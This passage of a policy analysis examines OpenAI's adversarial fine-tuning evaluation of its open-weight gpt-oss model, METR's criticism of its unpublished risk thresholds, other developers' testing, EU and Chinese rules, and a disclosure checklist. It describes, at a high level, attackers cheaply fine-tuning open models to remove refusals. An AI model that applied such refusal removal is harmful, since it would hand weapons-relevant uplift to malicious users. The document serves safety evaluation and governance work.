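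The third proposal was to measure how much an open model could help an attacker when a closed model refuses. An evaluator would score the closed model's refusals as zero, then substitute the open model's answers. OpenAI replied that closed models refused its harmless proxy questions only on the Gryphon test, so the calculation would show little about real malicious tasks. The objection is sound, but it also exposes a weakness in the main comparison. If closed models answer the proxy questions but refuse real malicious requests, the proxy scores leave out part of what an open model adds.

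### The unpublished threshold

OpenAI says it clarified its criteria for High after the review. METR disagrees, saying that OpenAI has not published clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or its reasons for them. OpenAI first told METR that it decides whether a model reaches High through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (fixed before the tests) for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

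OpenAI has published an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench but no rule for combining the tests, and the conclusion can depend on which rule is used. The fully altered gpt-oss scored above the experts on Gryphon, below them on both troubleshooting tests, and between the two expert baselines (63 and 80 per cent) on tacit knowledge. The table applies some possible rules to these four results.

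| Tests a model must pass to count as High | If passing tacit knowledge takes 63% | If it takes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | High | High |
| At least two | High | Not High |
| At least three | Not High | Not High |
| All four | Not High | Not High |

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row, if any, resembles its actual rule, so even a reader who accepts every score in the paper can't check that the model is below High. A strict rule may well be right, since an attacker who can't troubleshoot will probably fail.

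The best argument for OpenAI's position is that a fixed rule can give the wrong answer when a test is faulty. The early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and a company that applied the test's threshold mechanically might have rated a model too high. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should consider how sound the methods were as well as the scores, and METR acknowledges that the holistic process is consistent with this.

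Publishing a threshold would still leave room for judgement. OpenAI could state the score it expected to treat as High, then explain in writing why a particular result should count for more or less. Readers could then tell whether it had a good reason for an exception or had changed the threshold after seeing the scores. METR would ideally have developers publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, so as a compromise it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

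The compromise would put little burden on OpenAI if the thresholds already exist. If a company worries that publishing them would tempt people to train models to score just below the line, it could show them to reviewers in confidence instead. METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

OpenAI's answer includes "available safeguards", which is also odd because a High rating is meant to describe only what a model can do. If safeguards can influence the rating, the rating becomes hard to separate from the decision to release.

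METR's criticism is limited in scope because OpenAI asked it whether the criteria were clear and the evidence properly elicited, but not whether the thresholds were right. Even a published threshold could be too high, and checking this would require evidence of how well scores predict real harm.

### Other developers

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. The other nine included Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. None of those nine developers reported tests of altered versions, although five described some effort to keep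 harmful material out of the training data.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may do more than it reports, so their count is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what developers do in private. The count stops in October 2025. A later survey by Paskov and colleagues, which ran to April 2026, found that most model families met none of four recommended practices. This suggests that reporting did not improve much in the six months after the count ended.

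At least one other developer has since tested altered models. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test.

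The report is much less detailed than OpenAI's. It gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models. It describes training the models to comply, but not further training in a dangerous field, so the simulated attacker appears closer to someone making the $200 alteration than to OpenAI's well-funded team. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

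Thinking Machines also hired four outside organisations to test Inkling before the release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and weapons. The company doesn't say whether FAR.AI had the altered versions. If it had only the standard model, the outside testing didn't cover what an attacker could do with an altered one, and nobody independent has checked the fine-tuning study.

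Thinking Machines based its release decision mainly on marginal risk. It says that comparable or stronger models were already available to download, and that Inkling was not at the frontier. According to Axios, the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a result close to theirs is fairly unsurprising. The usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small advances add up. Thinking Machines accepts that finding no advance is not enough by itself, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. It plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping a release.

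Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026. A copy of the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks among the areas Meta considered, and gives the model a rating for chemical and biological risk. For an open-weight model, such a rating is useful only if the developer also says whether it applies to the model as released or with its refusals removed.

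Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This order gives outsiders time to find problems while the company can still keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues don't mention adversarial fine-tuning when describing the release, though elsewhere they call it a necessary step before any open-weight release.

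Once a model's weights are public, government institutes can test it without the developer's permission. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of leading open-weight models with the frontier in cybersecurity. Tests done after release can correct a developer's claims and inform its next release, but an institute needs earlier access to affect the current one. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models need the full weights and internal states, because an auditor who can only send prompts can't simulate tampering.

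### What rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing altered models. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, evaluators should match the elicitation that people seeking to misuse a model could realistically achieve. For an open-weight model, that elicitation should include removing refusals, which is cheap and common. It need not include everything OpenAI did, because an evaluator could argue that a realistic attacker has less money and worse data.

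According to Tse and colleagues, the code requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. It also treats anyone who later changes a model enough to significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the provider of a general-purpose model. A biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result could therefore have duties of its own. An anonymous person who strips out refusals and uploads the model is unlikely to comply, so this rule can't replace testing by the original developer.

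China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee, also covers open models. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and their responsibilities. These measures can guide people who want to behave responsibly, but a developer can't use them to find out how dangerous an altered model would be.

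Tse and colleagues' own framework is more specific, though it has no legal force. They recommend full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modifications, including maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they suggest a staged or restricted release. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release, so that companies don't rely on results for an older version.

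### What a report should disclose

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering. A report can't remove this uncertainty, but it can give other people enough information to find mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with a disclosure standard called STREAM, similarly says that publishing evaluations lets third parties scrutinise the methods.

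Readers can misunderstand even clear reports. Zhang writes that gpt-oss scored just 1.2 points below o3 on "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", which is the name of a single multiple-choice test. On ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting more directly, the gap was 11 points. A report should therefore describe each test and give its score separately.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, including hazardous questions, specialist training data and exact training settings. A developer can show these to reviewers in confidence, then publish a description of what they saw and what they concluded. Everything in the following checklist can be published without giving an attacker instructions.

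| What to disclose | What it lets a reader check | What OpenAI disclosed for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill, money, data, time and team size | Whether the test leaves out a likely or stronger attacker | Everything except time and team size |
| Refusal rates before and after alteration, including on the test questions | Whether refusals still hide ability | A rate near zero after training, and which tests had refusals |
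| General ability before and after removing refusals | Whether the alteration damaged the model | A statement that training can preserve GPQA performance |
| Which models had web access, what was blocked, and how evaluators looked for copied answers | Whether leaked answers or unequal access affected the scores | The models with browsers and the main precautions |
| The score after each alteration | How much each kind of attacker gains | Yes, for the main biology tests |
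| Scores with different amounts of training and numbers of attempts | Whether more effort would still help | Repeated attempts, but not different amounts of training data |
| The number of questions and runs, with margins of error | Whether a difference could be chance | Many of the counts and some of the margins |
| How evaluators treated the comparison models | Whether the estimate of marginal risk is fair | That the open rivals had no browser or special training on the main tests |
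| The threshold, the rule for combining tests, and when the developer fixed them | Whether the conclusion follows from the scores | An indicative threshold for one test, but no combining rule |
| What reviewers saw, the terms they worked under, and every recommendation declined | How independent and thorough the review was | The materials, the totals and three declined recommendations; METR published its terms |
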